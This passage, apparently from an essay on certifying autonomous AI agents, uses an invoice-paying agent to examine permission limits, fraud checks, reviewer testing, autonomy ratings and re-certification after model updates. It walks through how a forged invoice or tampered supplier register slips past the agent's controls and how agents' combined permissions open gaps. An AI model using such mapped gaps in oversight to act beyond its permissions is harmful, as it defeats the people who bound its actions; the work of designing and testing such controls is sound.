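A list of approved invoice types would help, just as Hsu and colleagues limit an agent to listed uses. But a program that must assign every invoice to a known type would probably label the builder's invoice as ordinary. A stricter rule would require the program to account for every line of an invoice and send any invoice with an unexplained line for clearance. This rule would catch the builder's invoice, but it would also raise false alarms over Christmas greetings and changes of address. It would fail if the 10 per cent term appeared only in the contract.

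Bilal and colleagues offer another test, designed for network changes. If two actions would both pass the checks but have different effects, the agent must ask the user which one they want. Payments of $3,600 and $4,000 might both pass here, so the agent should ask, but it can do so only if it has thought of paying $3,600.

A statistical detector might also flag the invoice. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats spotting requests outside a system's scope as out-of-distribution detection, and its method works without labelled examples of them. But a builder's invoice looks much like any other invoice, and in the tests on photographs, detectors missed most of the unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones.

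A thief breaks into a supplier's email account and finds an order for $4,200 of pipe fittings that the warehouse has already received. The thief sends a forged invoice from the supplier's real address with a different bank account on it. The signature is valid, the order matches, the amount is under the limit, logging is working and a reviewer is available, so the agent pays the thief without asking anyone.

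None of the five minima covers the bank account, an omission like the missing air temperature in Kaakai and colleagues' take-off model. The company can catch this forgery by adding a sixth minimum, that the account must match the supplier register, and requiring a telephone call before anyone changes the register.

A more patient thief could defeat the sixth minimum too, by persuading an employee three months earlier to skip the call and change the register. Every signal would then be the same as for a genuine invoice. More cautious settings would not help, because the agent would have no reason to be uncertain.

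The scheme can still limit the loss. Suppose the company contacts its suppliers once a week, using details from the original contracts, to confirm that they received their money. The thief can take at most the daily limit on each working day between checks:

maximum loss = $20,000 × 5 = $100,000

Daily confirmation would cut this to $20,000. The limit holds no matter how convincing the forgery is, as long as the thief cannot also alter the payment service.

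### What a rating would certify

A pilot can take an instrument rating to another employer, but an agent's rating would have to be tied to a particular deployment. Hsu and colleagues define a deployment by its model version, harness, tools, credentials, environment, and the person accountable for it. For example, a model that pays invoices safely at one company might have permission to edit the supplier register at another.

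For the invoice agent, an assessor could test four things:

- how accurately it pays ordinary invoices;
- whether the scheme stops invoices that breach each minimum;
- whether the exit leaves every payment in the right state; and
- whether reviewers notice mistakes.

Good results on one test should not make up for bad results on another. Hsu and colleagues use "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions that a high average cannot offset. An agent that paid 99.9 per cent of ordinary invoices correctly would still fail if it sent one payment without the required clearance.

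Reviewers need testing because the middle regime depends on them. Hsu and colleagues would test them with planted mistakes and block those payments before any money moves. If the records show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the deployment moves to a higher tier of autonomy, regardless of its settings. The company would then need stronger evidence for an agent it thought it was supervising closely.

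A rating should also show who did the testing. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, level 1 is based on the company's own documents, level 2 on its own tests and level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. Autonomy, domain, actions and controls each get a level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. An agent is therefore at level 1 if an independent assessor has tested its permissions but the company has only documented its domain.

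*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy an agent may work at. To find an agent's level, testers first let it work alone, then add human help until it completes enough of the tasks. For an agent that pays invoices, the tasks would have to include some invoices it should refuse. Otherwise an agent that paid every invoice, including forged ones, would appear to need no help.

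### When a new model voids the rating

A model update should normally suspend permission to act alone, even if the new model is better on average, because it may read a smudged total differently or fill in gaps more often. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* keeps the architecture's structure after an update but requires fresh estimates of every probability. In Hsu and colleagues' bank example, a new version from the vendor suspends the agent's Profile until somebody retests it.

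The company can keep using the agent in the meantime. It could require a clearance for every payment, or run the new version, without permission to pay, alongside the old one and compare their decisions. An assessor could repeat the test with invoices that breach the minima. If 300 such invoices were tested and all were stopped, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

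An urgent security fix is harder to handle because the old version may be dangerous and nobody has tested the new one. Requiring a clearance for every payment is then the sensible choice, and holding all payments is safer if the fault affects the payment service.

Changes outside the model can matter as much as replacing it. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a Profile if the agent gains a new use or a more consequential kind of action, or if the company removes a critical control. The Profiles in their two worked examples also expire after a month. They have not settled which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only a partial one. If every small correction voided the rating, companies would have a reason to put off useful repairs or describe large changes as small ones.

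### When nobody can list the conditions

One objection is that few agents have a job as narrow as paying invoices. A general office assistant might be asked to "sort out the complaint from our pipe supplier", which could involve reading a contract, checking a delivery, apologising or paying a bill. Nobody can write minima for every situation the assistant might meet.

But the company can still list what the assistant is able to do. It might let the assistant read orders, draft replies and create pending payments, but technically block it from sending payments or editing the supplier register. However badly the assistant misunderstands the complaint, the worst it can then do with the company's money is submit a bad payment for review.

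Hsu and colleagues take this approach to platforms on which employees build their own agents. One such platform, at the payments company Stripe, connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They accept that the domain of such a platform is open, so they propose certifying a ceiling instead. No agent on the platform may exceed a stated level of autonomy, take certain classes of action or reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that agents stay within the ceiling, which makes it easier to test than a claim that they work well. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that certifying the ceiling does not establish the quality of the agents' work.

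Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody intended. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. An assistant that cannot send payments therefore cannot get the invoice agent to send one for it. But another agent with permission to edit the supplier register could enter a thief's bank account there, and the invoice agent would pay into that account the next day. The rule would not prevent this, because neither agent called the other. Finding such problems requires testing the agents together.

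Many permissions are also too broad to separate harmless actions from harmful ones. An assistant allowed to send email can thank a supplier or promise to pay a disputed bill. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has a category for risky actions that no instruction forbids but that a professional would confirm first. Software can enforce a $5,000 limit without understanding the invoice, but to recognise an unwise promise it has to understand the email. The company could require a person to approve every message to a supplier, but that would involve people again in much of the work it bought the assistant to do.
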